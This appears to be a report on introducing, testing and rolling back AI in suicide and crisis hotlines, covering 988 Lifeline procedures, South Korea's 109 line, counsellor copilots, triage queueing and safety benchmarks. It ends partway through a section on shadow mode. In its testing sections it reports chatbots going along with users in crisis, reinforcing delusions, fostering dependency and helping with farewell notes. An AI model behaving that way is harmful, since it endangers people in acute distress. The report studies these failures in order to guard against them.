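# Staged deployment and rollback when AI replaces human crisis services

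## What crisis services do and how AI takes over their work

A crisis service is a phone, text or chat service for people in acute distress or danger, such as a suicide hotline or an emergency line. Trained staff or volunteers find out how much danger the person is in, talk with them, and try to leave them safer. Over the past decade, some of these services have given part of that work to software, and current AI models can hold a whole conversation on their own. *Substitution* means giving AI all or part of the work that a human frontline worker did.

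An organisation can hand crisis work over to AI all at once or in stages. *Staged deployment* means introducing a system to growing shares of users or tasks, with a decision before each increase. A *rollback* undoes the change when the system fails. Software engineers developed both practices for changes that are usually easy to undo. On a crisis line, a rollback may be very hard because the people who used to do the work may no longer be there.

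### A contact from first message to close

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 independent centres that share the number 988. It publishes its rules, so one can follow a contact through it step by step. *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for the US Congress, reports that the Lifeline's system routed about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to the centres from July 2022 to September 2025.

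A person dials, texts or opens a chat window and picks a service from a menu, and the system sends them to a local centre. If nobody there answers within about two minutes (five for texts and chats), the contact goes to a national backup centre. Backup counsellors know less about the clinics near the caller, so a quicker answer can mean a less detailed referral. The backup centres work only in English, so people who choose the Spanish service have no backup and wait until someone answers.

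988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024 Supplemental Guide* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone two questions within roughly the first five minutes or the first five to seven messages: whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can choose the wording. If the person answers yes to the first question, the counsellor makes a fuller assessment of their desire to die, their intent, their capability, and the "buffers" that protect them. If they answer yes to the second, the counsellor must find out at once whether an attempt is under way.

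Centres may also grade the answers. Under Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures*, suicidal thoughts without a plan count as low risk, a plan without immediate intention as moderate, and an attempt that is under way or likely soon as high. Centres can use such grades for *triage*, which means sorting contacts by urgency to decide who gets help first and from whom.

The counsellor then listens, fills in missing information, and works out a safety plan with the person. Ideally the plan is written down and lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people and professionals they can turn to, and steps to make their surroundings safer. Before the conversation ends, the counsellor can refer the person to local services and offer a follow-up. Under Behavioral Health Link's *988 Requirements for Follow Up* (2025), those who accept should get at least two further contacts, and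 at each one the counsellor reassesses the risk and revises the plan.

In a few contacts, the counsellor believes that the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless somebody acts. This risk is called "imminent". Even then, 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to look for the least invasive way of keeping the person safe. They may send emergency services without consent only as a last resort, when the person can't or won't help keep themselves safe or an attempt is already in progress. A supervisor must be reachable at all hours and must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours.

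Much of this depends on what a staff member believes. The definition of imminent risk refers to that belief directly, and a second person is available to question it. When software runs the conversation, it isn't obvious what should replace that belief.

### Why organisations turn to AI

The most obvious reason for crisis services to use AI is that many calls go unanswered. In January 2024 South Korea merged several counselling hotlines into a single suicide prevention number, 109. The new number was easy to remember, and calls rose from 219,650 in 2023 to 352,914 in 2025. By the first quarter of 2026 the line was getting 1,118 calls a day and answering 532 of them, or 48%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not Missing a Single Call*. The counsellors could take at most 580 calls a day, so they could not have closed the gap by working harder. Nearly two thirds of the demand came between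 4 p.m. and 3 a.m.

The government planned mainly to hire more people. AI would play a smaller part, helping counsellors write up each session in 5 minutes instead of 20. At 532 calls a day, this would free about 133 staff hours daily without any caller talking to a machine, so a chatbot is not the only option for services that want to shorten their queues.

A lack of money and exhausted staff both push helplines toward AI. Many helplines are underfunded and understaffed, as *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) points out, and vendors market AI to them as a solution to problems of scale and speed. Counsellors on text lines also handle several conversations at once while managing suicide risk. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) links these conditions to burnout and turnover, and each departure leaves the remaining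 staff with more to do.

A labour dispute can also give managers a reason to replace staff with AI that has nothing to do with callers. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States closed its helpline in 2023, shortly after the staff had formed a union, while still offering a chatbot named Tessa. An outside reviewer should probably ask about labour disputes early.

### How much the human gives up

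The mildest form of substitution is the *copilot*, an AI that drafts replies or advice for a human worker, who decides what to send. On the Indian WhatsApp line that Pham and colleagues studied, counsellors can request a draft, then edit it, send it or discard it.

Volunteers also sometimes start using AI as a copilot without any manager deciding on it, and an organisation can't stage or roll back a deployment it doesn't know about. Volunteers at Crisis Text Line, a US text service, told Neville that they looked up advice in ChatGPT during their work, and one described pasting in excerpts of real conversations to get suggested replies.

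At the next stage, software triages people before they reach a human. It scans incoming messages for words and phrases that may signal high risk and moves the senders up the queue. Crisis Text Line uses AI this way while keeping human counsellors in charge of every conversation. Humans no longer choose who waits, and they may have trouble noticing the software's mistakes, because a suicidal person ranked too low looks like anyone else in the queue until somebody talks to them.

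With overflow or night cover, the AI talks to people itself, but only when no human is free. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic launches voice AI agent to help behavioral health orgs* describes a voice agent that the software company Limbic is offering to US behavioural health providers, starting with overflow calls. These calls are to intake lines, where people ask to become patients, rather than crisis lines. The 109 figures show why overflow cover is appealing, since half the callers got no answer. The problem is the *handoff*, the transfer of a live conversation from AI to a person, because an AI that works only when every human is busy will need handoffs just when nobody is free to receive them.

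In full replacement, the AI takes every contact. Humans may still read transcripts or supervise, but none of them has the job of talking to callers, so a handoff reaches a person only if the organisation pays people to stand by for it.

Some services decline to hand their work over to AI. Trans Lifeline, a US line for transgender people, promises that its support is always human-led. Callers may well approve. In a 2022 Australian survey that Neville cites, Jennifer Ma and colleagues found that about half of respondents would be less likely to use a crisis line that relied on automation. The survey predates ChatGPT, and people's answers to a survey are weak evidence of what they do in a crisis. Still, any measurement of how well the AI did will miss callers who stayed away because of it.

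### Changing a live service in stages

The 988 network has already made one staged, properly measured change, which did not involve AI. In August 2023, the network's administrator and the federal agency that oversees it introduced a new recorded greeting and new hold music alongside the old ones, and assigned callers to a version by the last four digits of their phone numbers. *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports that after four weeks and 393,789 calls, the share of calls that reached a counsellor was 0.7 percentage points higher with the new version. The new version was then introduced for all callers.

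The trial also had an unintended effect. Callers who heard the new greeting were about 4 percentage points more likely to press 1, the option for veterans, which sent about 8,700 extra calls to the Veterans Crisis Line. Some of those callers may not have been veterans. If rewording a few seconds of recorded speech can do that, a system that composes its own sentences is likely to have unexpected effects too, and it is better to discover them while some calls are still handled the old way.

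A *stage gate* is a set of conditions, written in advance, that the system must meet before the next stage begins. For the greeting, the condition might have been that it connects at least as many callers as the old one. Writing the conditions in advance matters because people who have spent months on a project tend to accept whatever results they get as good enough.

*Shadow mode* means running the AI on live contacts without letting its output reach anyone in need. For example, a triage model ranks the queue while counsellors work through it as usual, and someone later compares the model's ranking with the order the counsellors followed. *Change control* is the set of rules on who may alter a live system and what notice, testing and approval each change requires. These rules must cover suppliers as well as staff, because a supplier's update can change what callers hear even when the crisis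 line has changed nothing.

*Fallback capacity* is the trained human staff who could take the work back, and how soon they could do so. For example, forty former counsellors who would need three months to return could not take over tonight.

### Two kinds of rollback

A *software rollback* means switching off an AI system or returning it to an earlier version. During the 988 trial, half the callers still heard the old greeting, so a rollback would have meant playing it to the other half as well. When the earlier version is still in place, a rollback takes seconds, or hours if there are complications.

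A *service rollback* means returning the work itself to human staff. This requires counsellors who know the procedure, enough of them to cover the night shift, and supervisors they can reach. An organisation that has let these staff go must recruit and train new ones. South Korea began recruiting for its 109 crisis line in late May 2026 and was still increasing staff numbers in mid-November (이, 2026, *李 “개똥밭에 뒹굴어도 이승이 낫다고 하지 않습니까”…109 도움 못 받은 50대 사연에*, *Segye Ilbo*), even though the president was pressing for speed.

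The effect of a software rollback on callers depends on what the AI replaced. Without a copilot, counsellors type their own sentences, perhaps more slowly. Without the triage model, the service orders the queue as it did before. If AI overflow cover is switched off, some calls go unanswered again, which is bad but no worse than before the launch. If the AI has replaced all the counsellors, switching it off leaves the service unable to answer anyone.

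A manager can always turn the AI system off, but that may help very little if the organisation has no fallback capacity. Such an organisation also has a reason to keep a faulty system running, since a bad answer can look better than none, and the people judging whether the system is bad enough to stop will know that.

### What sets crisis work apart

Most errors in ordinary customer service are small and frequent, and customers point them out, but the worst errors on a crisis line are rare and can be fatal. If a system fails dangerously in one contact out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 contacts has about a 90% chance of showing no such failure, which could make the system look safer than it is.

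A crisis service also can't count on hearing from the people it fails. In the four months before the greeting trial, callers abandoned about 44% of 1.8 million calls to 988 before the system had routed them anywhere, and 11% of the remaining calls while waiting for a counsellor, according to OES. Some of these were surely wrong numbers, but the records don't distinguish them from calls by people who lost their nerve. South Korea's suicide prevention text service had an average wait of 20 minutes in the first eight months of 2026, and the foundation that runs it kept no count of the people who gave up, according to 안 (2026) in the *Hankyoreh* newspaper article *청년 자살예방 문자상담 대기만 20분…기다리다 떠나도 대책 없어*. The foundation's head told a parliamentary committee that anonymity made those people hard to trace. A retailer can use its complaint rate as a rough alarm, but complaints to a crisis service may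 not rise when it fails people, because those people have gone.

Unlike a customer with a missing parcel, a crisis caller who doesn't get help may also never try again. Some do, as the 988 trial hints. When OES counted everyone who got through by phone within 24 hours, the new greeting's advantage shrank to 0.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. But a service can't rely on repeat calls. The man in his fifties whose case 이 reported had asked 109 for help several times, without getting proper support, before he died.

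Despite their differences from crisis lines, benefits offices and customer service lines are informative, mainly because they automated first and on a large scale. Organisations there have cut staff, put software in front of the public, found out what it got wrong, and tried to bring staff back. Some left records that include figures. The stakes in benefits work can also be high, since a stopped payment can leave someone unable to pay rent.

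A crisis line can learn a good deal from a company that could not get its trained staff back when it needed them, because a crisis line that has dismissed its counsellors would face the same recruiting and training while callers waited. A chatbot's success with refunds, however, is almost no evidence of how it would handle a caller with a plan to die.

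## Choosing which part of the work AI should take

The evidence for using AI in a crisis service is much better for some jobs than for others. Researchers have followed a copilot on a live crisis line for seven months. The evidence on AI that speaks to callers before any counsellor does consists of a mathematical model and a few early projects. People have mostly argued about full replacement rather than measured its effects.

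### The copilot on an Indian WhatsApp line

The line that Pham and colleagues studied offers free support around the clock. In March 2025 it added a copilot to the counsellors' chat software. Counsellors can request drafts, which appear in a panel beside the conversation. More than 200 counsellors have had access to the copilot, and it has supported over a million of their messages. Its use is optional, though managers encourage it.

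To see how counsellors used the drafts, the researchers compared them with the replies that clients received. They started with 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors and scored the overlap using BLEU, a measure that equals 1 when two texts match word for word. In 27,778 cases, or 29.5%, the counsellor had changed the draft substantially. At most, the other 70.5% were sent more or less as the AI wrote them, but that group apparently also includes drafts that counsellors rejected.

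Even a somewhat lower share would mean that the AI wrote much of what these clients read. A counsellor might send a draft unchanged because it was good, or because two other people were waiting and there was no time to read it closely. The edit count would be the same in both cases. A service could test whether its counsellors read drafts closely by putting a few bad ones into training exercises and counting how many they catch.

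When counsellors did edit messages, they mostly cut. They removed a question in 55% of the edited messages and a statement of empathy in 33.5%. They reworded a question in 25.7%, made the message more specific in 16.5%, and added empathy in only 7.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the edits into these categories, which can overlap, and the researchers checked a random sample. Some of the counsellors the researchers observed at work removed or softened early questions so that the client could lead the conversation.

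That sounds like good counselling, but crisis line counsellors ask some questions for safety. A 988 counsellor has to ask about suicidal thoughts, for example, and the study's categories do not separate that kind of question from one about a breakup. A service that copies this design should log risk questions separately.

Of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98% called the copilot helpful, 80% said it made them more efficient and 79% said it reduced their stress. The most common complaints were that it was repetitive and missed context, and some counsellors said it pushed clients toward solutions before they had finished talking. The researchers surveyed only counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, so the results exclude anyone who gave up on it sooner.

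Counsellors disagreed about whether the copilot helped them keep clients physically safe. Nine of the 20 with less than six months' experience agreed that it did, compared with 29 of the 36 with more experience, including six of the seven who had worked there for over three years. In the survey, 11 people said the copilot helped most in suicide and self-harm cases, while eight said it helped least in those cases.

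Workload may explain part of this split. One veteran who often handles three clients at once said that the copilot could suggest extra safety checks. A newcomer who takes one client at a time said, of high-risk cases, "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot." A manager who gives the copilot to new staff as a safeguard is giving it to the people who trust it least for that purpose. The survey doesn't show whether their lower trust is justified or comes from inexperience, and the groups are small.

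The study did not measure what happened to the clients. Nearly all its favourable findings are counsellors' opinions from a single organisation, and several of the researchers work for or own shares in health technology companies. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the same line, in which counsellors with the copilot did better on 23 measures of counselling quality. Those measures are closer to what a manager needs than a satisfaction score, but a conversation can score well on them and still leave the client in danger.

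The researchers also did not compare the copilot with an AI working alone. They note that in other settings, some studies have found that people working with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, while others have found that the combination beats both. If the first result held on crisis lines, keeping a human in the conversation would lower its quality. Pham and colleagues reply that clients' wishes matter too, and that many clients want a person.

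They are less sure that approving finished drafts keeps a counsellor engaged. More than half of the counsellors they interviewed worried about losing their skills, which would matter if the work ever had to go back to them. One alternative is a copilot that offers only a safety flag or a single sentence of empathy and leaves the counsellor to write the rest, though this might save less time.

### How better triage can make a queue worse

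A copilot can't help callers until a counsellor picks up, so a service with long queues may want AI to talk to everyone first and pass on the people who most need a human. *When AI Listens First* (2026) studies this arrangement with a queueing model, a set of equations for how people arrive, wait, get served or give up. In the model, every caller begins with an AI that judges their risk and offers emotional support. The AI escalates some callers to counsellors, and callers who wait too long may hang up.

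In the model, improving the AI doesn't always improve the service. More accurate triage or better emotional support can leave the whole system no better, or worse, because of what happens in the queue.

Suppose a line gets 100 callers an hour, and 20 of them are at high risk. Counsellors can take 20 escalated callers an hour. They don't know who is most urgent, so every escalated caller has the same chance of getting through. Those who don't get through hang up. Callers the AI doesn't escalate finish their conversation with it.

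| Invented example, callers per hour | Original AI | Better AI | Better AI, set to be more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk callers escalated | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Other callers escalated | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Total escalated | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Chance of reaching a counsellor | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| High-risk callers who reach a counsellor | 15 | 16 | 8 |
| High-risk callers who hang up in the queue | 0 | 4 | 12 |
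| High-risk callers who talk only to the AI | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious setting clearly fails. The AI identifies every high-risk caller, so it would get a perfect score on a test of whether it recognises suicidal callers. But it also escalates 30 people who are not at high risk, and the number of high-risk callers who reach a counsellor falls from 15 to 8.

The AI in the middle column catches five more high-risk callers than the original AI and raises no extra false alarms, so its triage is better. Yet only one more high-risk caller reaches a counsellor, while four hang up. The original AI missed these five callers but at least talked to them. If hanging up is worth nothing to a caller and talking to the AI is worth more than a fifth as much as talking to a counsellor, the high-risk callers as a group were better off with the worse triage.

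The service still needs an AI that detects suicidal people, but it also needs to plan what happens after the AI finds them. If the AI ranked the 50 callers in the last column by risk and counsellors took the top 20, all the high-risk callers could reach a counsellor, provided the ranking was right. The AI could also keep talking to people while they wait, or the service could hire more counsellors. The service shouldn't let an engineer quietly make the AI less sensitive at 2 a.m. because few counsellors are on shift. Doing so would leave some high-risk people with a machine, so someone with clinical responsibility should make that decision openly.

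South Korea's 109 line receives 1,118 calls a day, and its counsellors can handle 580. An AI that answered first could therefore pass on at most 52% of callers without exceeding that capacity. The true limit would be lower, because calls cluster in the evening and those an AI escalates are probably longer than average.

*When AI Listens First* also shows that, under fairly mild conditions in its model, developers do best by putting all their effort into either triage or emotional support instead of dividing it. The better choice depends on how effective each is and how much they help each other. A manager might take this as a reason to be wary of a product that a vendor sells as good at everything. But the result doesn't justify neglecting the other job entirely, since a real service has a minimum standard for both.

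The equations use numbers such as how long callers wait before giving up, which the study advises helplines to work out in advance. Some can't do this yet. South Korea's text counselling service, for example, kept no count of the people who left its queue, so it would have to start counting before it could predict the effect of putting an AI at the front.

### Seoul's chatbot and its emergency call bot

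Seoul has been moving toward using AI as the first contact. In 2024 the city announced a suicide prevention strategy that included a chatbot. It also planned to increase its 24-hour hotline staff from 12 to 30 by 2026, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Seoul sets ambitious target to halve suicide rate by 2030*. In February 2026 *The Korea Herald* reported a plan to have people talk to a chatbot named Maeumi before they talk to human counsellors.

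Thirty staff can fill about seven seats at a time, before holidays and sick leave, because keeping one seat filled day and night takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people working 40 hours each. The hope is that a chatbot will reach people who would never have phoned. If it does, it will also find more people who need to talk to one of those staff. Anyone judging Maeumi should ask how many users it refers to a counsellor and how many of them get through, because both figures could get worse even as it holds more conversations.

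There is some reason to worry about the route from AI to human care. In a presentation on AI for young people's mental health in Korea, Park (2026) describes an AI counsellor that a Seoul city agency supported as a public demonstration. Park concludes that in Korea AI "opened the door, but the bridge [to human care] is still weak".

The city has also tried AI on 119, the number for fire and medical emergencies. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* reports that the city introduced a call bot in March 2025 that can take up to 240 waiting calls when a flood or other disaster overwhelms the line. The bot sorts the calls and connects urgent callers to a human call-taker first (Smart City Korea, 2025). It also identifies duplicate reports from the same area. Specialist agencies were still checking its reliability in July 2025.

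This is a sensible place to start, because otherwise nobody would answer the phone, but it is weak evidence that AI would work on a suicide line. A bot can save a lot of time by merging 20 reports of the same flooded underpass, since there may be only one emergency, whereas 20 suicidal callers each need separate help. People reporting a flood also usually want to make the danger clear, while a suicidal person may be trying to hide it.

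The national 109 line instead planned to increase its counsellors from 103 to 200, Asia Business Daily reports. If each counsellor kept taking as many calls as before, 200 could take about 1,126 a day, slightly more than the 1,118 that were coming in. Recruitment has been slow, and the evening peak would still be a problem, but hiring could in principle close most of the gap.

### Why some people want AI and others don't

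The most practical argument for AI contact is that an AI can answer at once, at any hour. Many people already use general-purpose chatbots this way. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. In a South Korean health ministry survey reported in Seoul Shinmun's *퇴사도 이별도 ‘AI 처방전’…6명 중 1명 그 조언 따랐다* (2026), 68.8% of people who had used AI in the past month had used it for emotional purposes. Many of them wanted company or comfort rather than help in a crisis. But 17.8% had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on an AI's advice.

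AI appeals to people in crisis for reasons besides speed. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. Some could not get professional help, while others did not want to burden anyone or feared being judged. More counsellors would help the first group, but perhaps not the second, who were reluctant to confide in a person.

The survey can't show how common such people are, because it included only people who had already used AI in a crisis. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people essential in a crisis. The researchers concluded that an AI should de-escalate any move toward harm and make the person readier to take a helpful step, such as contacting someone. Showing a hotline number may not be enough to do this, since earlier research cited in the study found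 that few people call a crisis line when a number appears without any connection to what they were doing.

But people who use crisis lines mostly want to talk to a person. Neville reports that in a 2022 Australian survey, both the general public and users of Lifeline, a large crisis service, overwhelmingly preferred a human to an automated system. In real conversations on the Indian WhatsApp line, 21.5% of clients who suspected they were talking to an AI said outright that they preferred a human. Nobody had asked them, so the true share is probably higher.

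Even when counsellors had no AI help, clients suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations, and this rate rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. A service can therefore lose some of its clients' trust because of AI before it has deployed any. A copilot may add to the problem, since some counsellors thought that instant replies and perfect grammar made clients suspicious. Of the 20 counsellors whom Pham and colleagues interviewed, 14 described using the copilot less after a client asked whether they were an AI.

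Consent is a separate matter from preference. The peer-support platform Koko caused a public outcry when it used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to rewrite messages to people seeking help without getting their informed consent. Neville writes that telling people about the AI can reduce their trust, but saying nothing can do more damage if they find out. Putting the disclosure in the terms of service hardly solves this problem, since a person in crisis may be in no state to read them.

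I think these two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the people studied had already chosen either ChatGPT or Lifeline's human service, so their preferences partly determined which group they were in. The obvious answer is to let callers choose. Pham and colleagues suggest something like this, in which willing callers would talk to an AI, with a human available if needed, and everyone else would go straight to a counsellor.

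They call its feasibility an open question, and there are at least two difficulties. If the choice is between an AI now and a person in 40 minutes, picking the AI is weak evidence of what the caller wants. And if the AI's callers later seem to be doing better, that may only be because people in less danger were more willing to talk to it.

### Where US state law draws the line

In some US states, the law may limit which work a service can give to AI. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to $10,000.

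Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, also from 2025, bars companies from offering an AI system programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care, and from claiming that a system can provide it. Fines run up to $15,000. Utah's House Bill 452, from the same year, allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

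It is unclear how far these laws apply to crisis work. Illinois defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, but it exempts peer support, which might cover the trained volunteers many crisis lines rely on. If a line falls under the Illinois act, the ban on detecting mental states might rule out triage software as well as chatbots, even though triage software doesn't converse with anyone. A copilot whose drafts a licensed counsellor reviews is more likely to be legal. National lines take contacts from every state, so they need a legal opinion on each state's laws, including any passed since 2025.

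### Questions that settle the choice

On the current evidence, paperwork is the safest job to give AI first, and assisting staff as a copilot is the next safest. A service needs a stronger case for letting AI decide who waits or talk to callers itself. The answers to five questions should show whether a particular service has that case.

1. **What is going wrong for callers now?** If nobody answers, the service needs more counsellor hours, and it should find out how many it could gain from hiring and from faster paperwork. If counsellors answer but struggle to find the words, a copilot may help. Triage software makes sense only when urgent callers are waiting behind less urgent ones.
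2. **How many handoffs can the counsellors take in the worst hour of the week?** A daily average will hide the problem. If the AI is likely to send more people than that, the service should settle who gets through first, and what happens to the others, before it takes a single live call.
3. **Can a caller refuse the AI, and how long will they then wait?** If the wait is much longer, the service is not really offering a choice.
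4. **Is this use of AI legal wherever the callers are?** The answer may differ between a copilot and a chatbot, and between licensed staff and volunteers.
5. **If the AI stopped working tonight, who would answer?** If the honest answer is nobody, the service is choosing full replacement, whatever the contract calls it.

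## Testing the system before callers depend on it

Once a service has chosen a job for the AI, it can test the AI on scripted cases, then in long simulated conversations, through reviews by clinicians and frontline staff, and finally in shadow mode on live contacts. This order puts the cheap tests first and uses real callers' conversations only after the AI has passed the other tests.

### Scripted cases

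A scripted case is a message or short exchange prepared in advance, with a standard for judging the reply. A service can run hundreds of them in an afternoon and repeat them whenever the software changes.

For *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues collected 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and sent them one at a time to Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using rules that psychologists and mental health practitioners helped write. The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast.

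Those averages obscure how the models handled crises, because about 60% of the messages involved no crisis. When the message was about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful. A service that sets one threshold for all its test cases could pass a model like that if enough of the cases were easy.

All five models had trouble with indirect messages. Someone in danger may ask for information instead of saying how they feel, and the models often just answered, even though they could label such messages as signs of a crisis. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a model bought now would perform, but a service should still include indirect questions in its own test cases.

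Newer models seem to fail mainly by leaving things out. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models for the AI data company Scale AI:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-OSS 120B and three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra)
- **Anthropic:** Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5
- **Google:** Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro
- **Meta:** Llama 4 Maverick, Muse Glimmer 30B, and Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3
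- **Others:** Inkling, two DeepSeek v4 models, two Qwen models, two Kimi models, GLM-5 and two Mistral models

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. Of these, 299 had one user message, and nearly all the rest had three. Each conversation came with a checklist of about ten items, such as giving the 988 number. An AI drafted most of the checklists, and clinicians rewrote them heavily and gave each item a weight. Three AI judges voted on whether the model's final reply met each item. The score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight, so a reply that meets items weighing 18 and 12 but misses one weighing 10 scores 30/40, or 75%.

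Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest at 41.2%, and the median model scored 71.4%. The median model met 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful content, but only 70.3% of those on pointing people to help and 46.0% of those on calming the situation. A test that checks only for harmful replies would miss most of these failures.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the steps toward help that the clinicians had listed. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases and found that the model had usually given generic advice where the clinicians wanted a particular service or safety step. It offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered none in 5.5%, which would be about 2% of all the crises the models recognised. The 35.3% figure is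 the study's best known, and it is easy to misread. *TIME* reported it as showing that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources" (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*).

A crisis line could give its AI much more detailed instructions than these models had, which might fix many of the omissions. When shown an item it had missed, a model could nearly always pick out a reply that met it. But when a model preferred a clinician's reply to its own, correctly named what its own lacked, and was then asked to write a new one, it included the missing element only 53% of the time. A model can likewise choose the right policy on a multiple-choice test and still not follow it in conversation, which is a reason to be wary of tests such as *EthicsMH* (Kasu, 2025), a set of 125 dilemmas about matters like confidentiality.

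Scripted cases can also expose faults outside the model. Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of runs, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of runs where the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of runs about suicide planning. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway they used to reach the model. A service should therefore test the whole product over the connection it will use.

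Public benchmarks won't cover a service's own rules. A 988 centre, for instance, would need test cases that check whether the AI asks the two required safety questions in the first few messages. It would also need cases in which callers are lonely or upset but in no danger, to measure how often the AI raises a false alarm.

### Long simulated conversations

People rarely put everything that matters into one message. A caller might mention a lost job, say ten minutes later that a neighbour has taken the dog, and then ask for help with a letter to a sister. None of these messages is alarming on its own, so testing the AI on single messages can't show whether it recognises the risk they suggest together.

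The AI's mistakes can also compound in long conversations. Each reply is based partly on the earlier ones, so if the AI assumes early on that the caller is just tired, its later replies may build on that assumption. A caller who has twice refused to phone anyone also puts pressure on the AI to stop suggesting it.

On DistressBench, models scored 68.5% on conversations with several messages and 74.2% on those with one. Rein and colleagues could not establish why, and the longer cases may be harder. The scoring also contributes to the gap, because it counts only the final reply. In 21% of the multi-message cases they examined, the AI had offered a way to get help in an earlier reply but did not repeat it in the last one. This omission matters more on the phone than in a text chat, where the caller can scroll up.

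Three messages is still a short conversation. In a separate exercise, testers held 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, trying to push it into mistakes, and recorded at least one serious failure in 18. The most common failure, in 15 conversations, was going along with a user in crisis. The model also fostered emotional dependency in ten conversations and reinforced psychosis in ten. Ordinary callers aren't trying to make the AI fail, so these results don't predict how often it would fail them.

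Researchers can run far more test conversations by having another AI play the user. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions. The newer models almost never encouraged suicide, but they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

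Many of the remaining problems arose when the user asked for help with a task. Models still wrote stories about suicide when the details suggested that the stories were about the user, and they sometimes helped with farewell notes. In 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, the company Mpathic also found that models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

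Simulated callers are only as realistic as their designers can make them. Transluce used anonymised information about real ChatGPT and Claude conversations to improve its simulated users, but people who phone a crisis line may behave differently from people who open a chatbot. An AI playing a caller may also be too cooperative, and probably won't go silent for ten minutes or hang up because a question felt cold. Experienced counsellors could play some of the callers, since they have dealt with people who do these things.

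### Review by clinicians and frontline staff

An AI judge can score thousands of replies, but people have to decide what counts as a good reply, and they don't always agree. Three clinicians checked a sample of the DistressBench replies against the checklists, and all three agreed on 75% of the items. But when Rein and colleagues asked them to rate whether each turn was safe, their agreement was barely better than chance.

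Reviewers disagreed even about whether a reply had recognised distress. Some checklist items covered whether it identified a possible suicide attempt, but nobody had settled whether the AI had to mention the possibility or could just act on it. A service should settle questions like this before the review begins. Reviewers will give more useful answers to a specific question, such as "Did the reply ask whether the person has taken anything?", than to "Was the reply safe?"

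Checklists can't replace the reviewers' overall judgement. Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the checklist items, compared with 58.2% for replies that a clinician would not have sent. The difference is small, though the clinicians also disagreed a lot about which replies they would send.

AI judges can do much of the sorting. The DistressBench judges, taken together, agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues got a less favourable result. Their two human experts were within one point of each other on 95% of replies, while the AI judge was within one point of an expert on 84%. It would be sensible for people to read every reply the AI judge marks as dangerous, plus a random sample of those it passes.

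Frontline staff should take part in testing because they notice things an outside clinician may not. They know which clinic has stopped answering its phone in the evening and how local teenagers talk about self-harm. They would also object to the length of some high-scoring replies. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, which a frightened person is unlikely to read on a phone. It fell from first place to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length.

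Reviewers will probably be fairer if the service mixes the system's replies with ones from its own counsellors and doesn't say who wrote which. But they read calmly, with time to think, and can't see how a reply would have affected the caller.

### Shadow mode on live contacts

Shadow mode shows how the AI performs on the contacts a service receives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran something very close to shadow mode as half of a randomised trial. From September 2018 to December 2019, software listened to emergency calls and estimated every second how likely it was that someone's heart had stopped. When the estimate passed a set threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or hid it and recorded the time.

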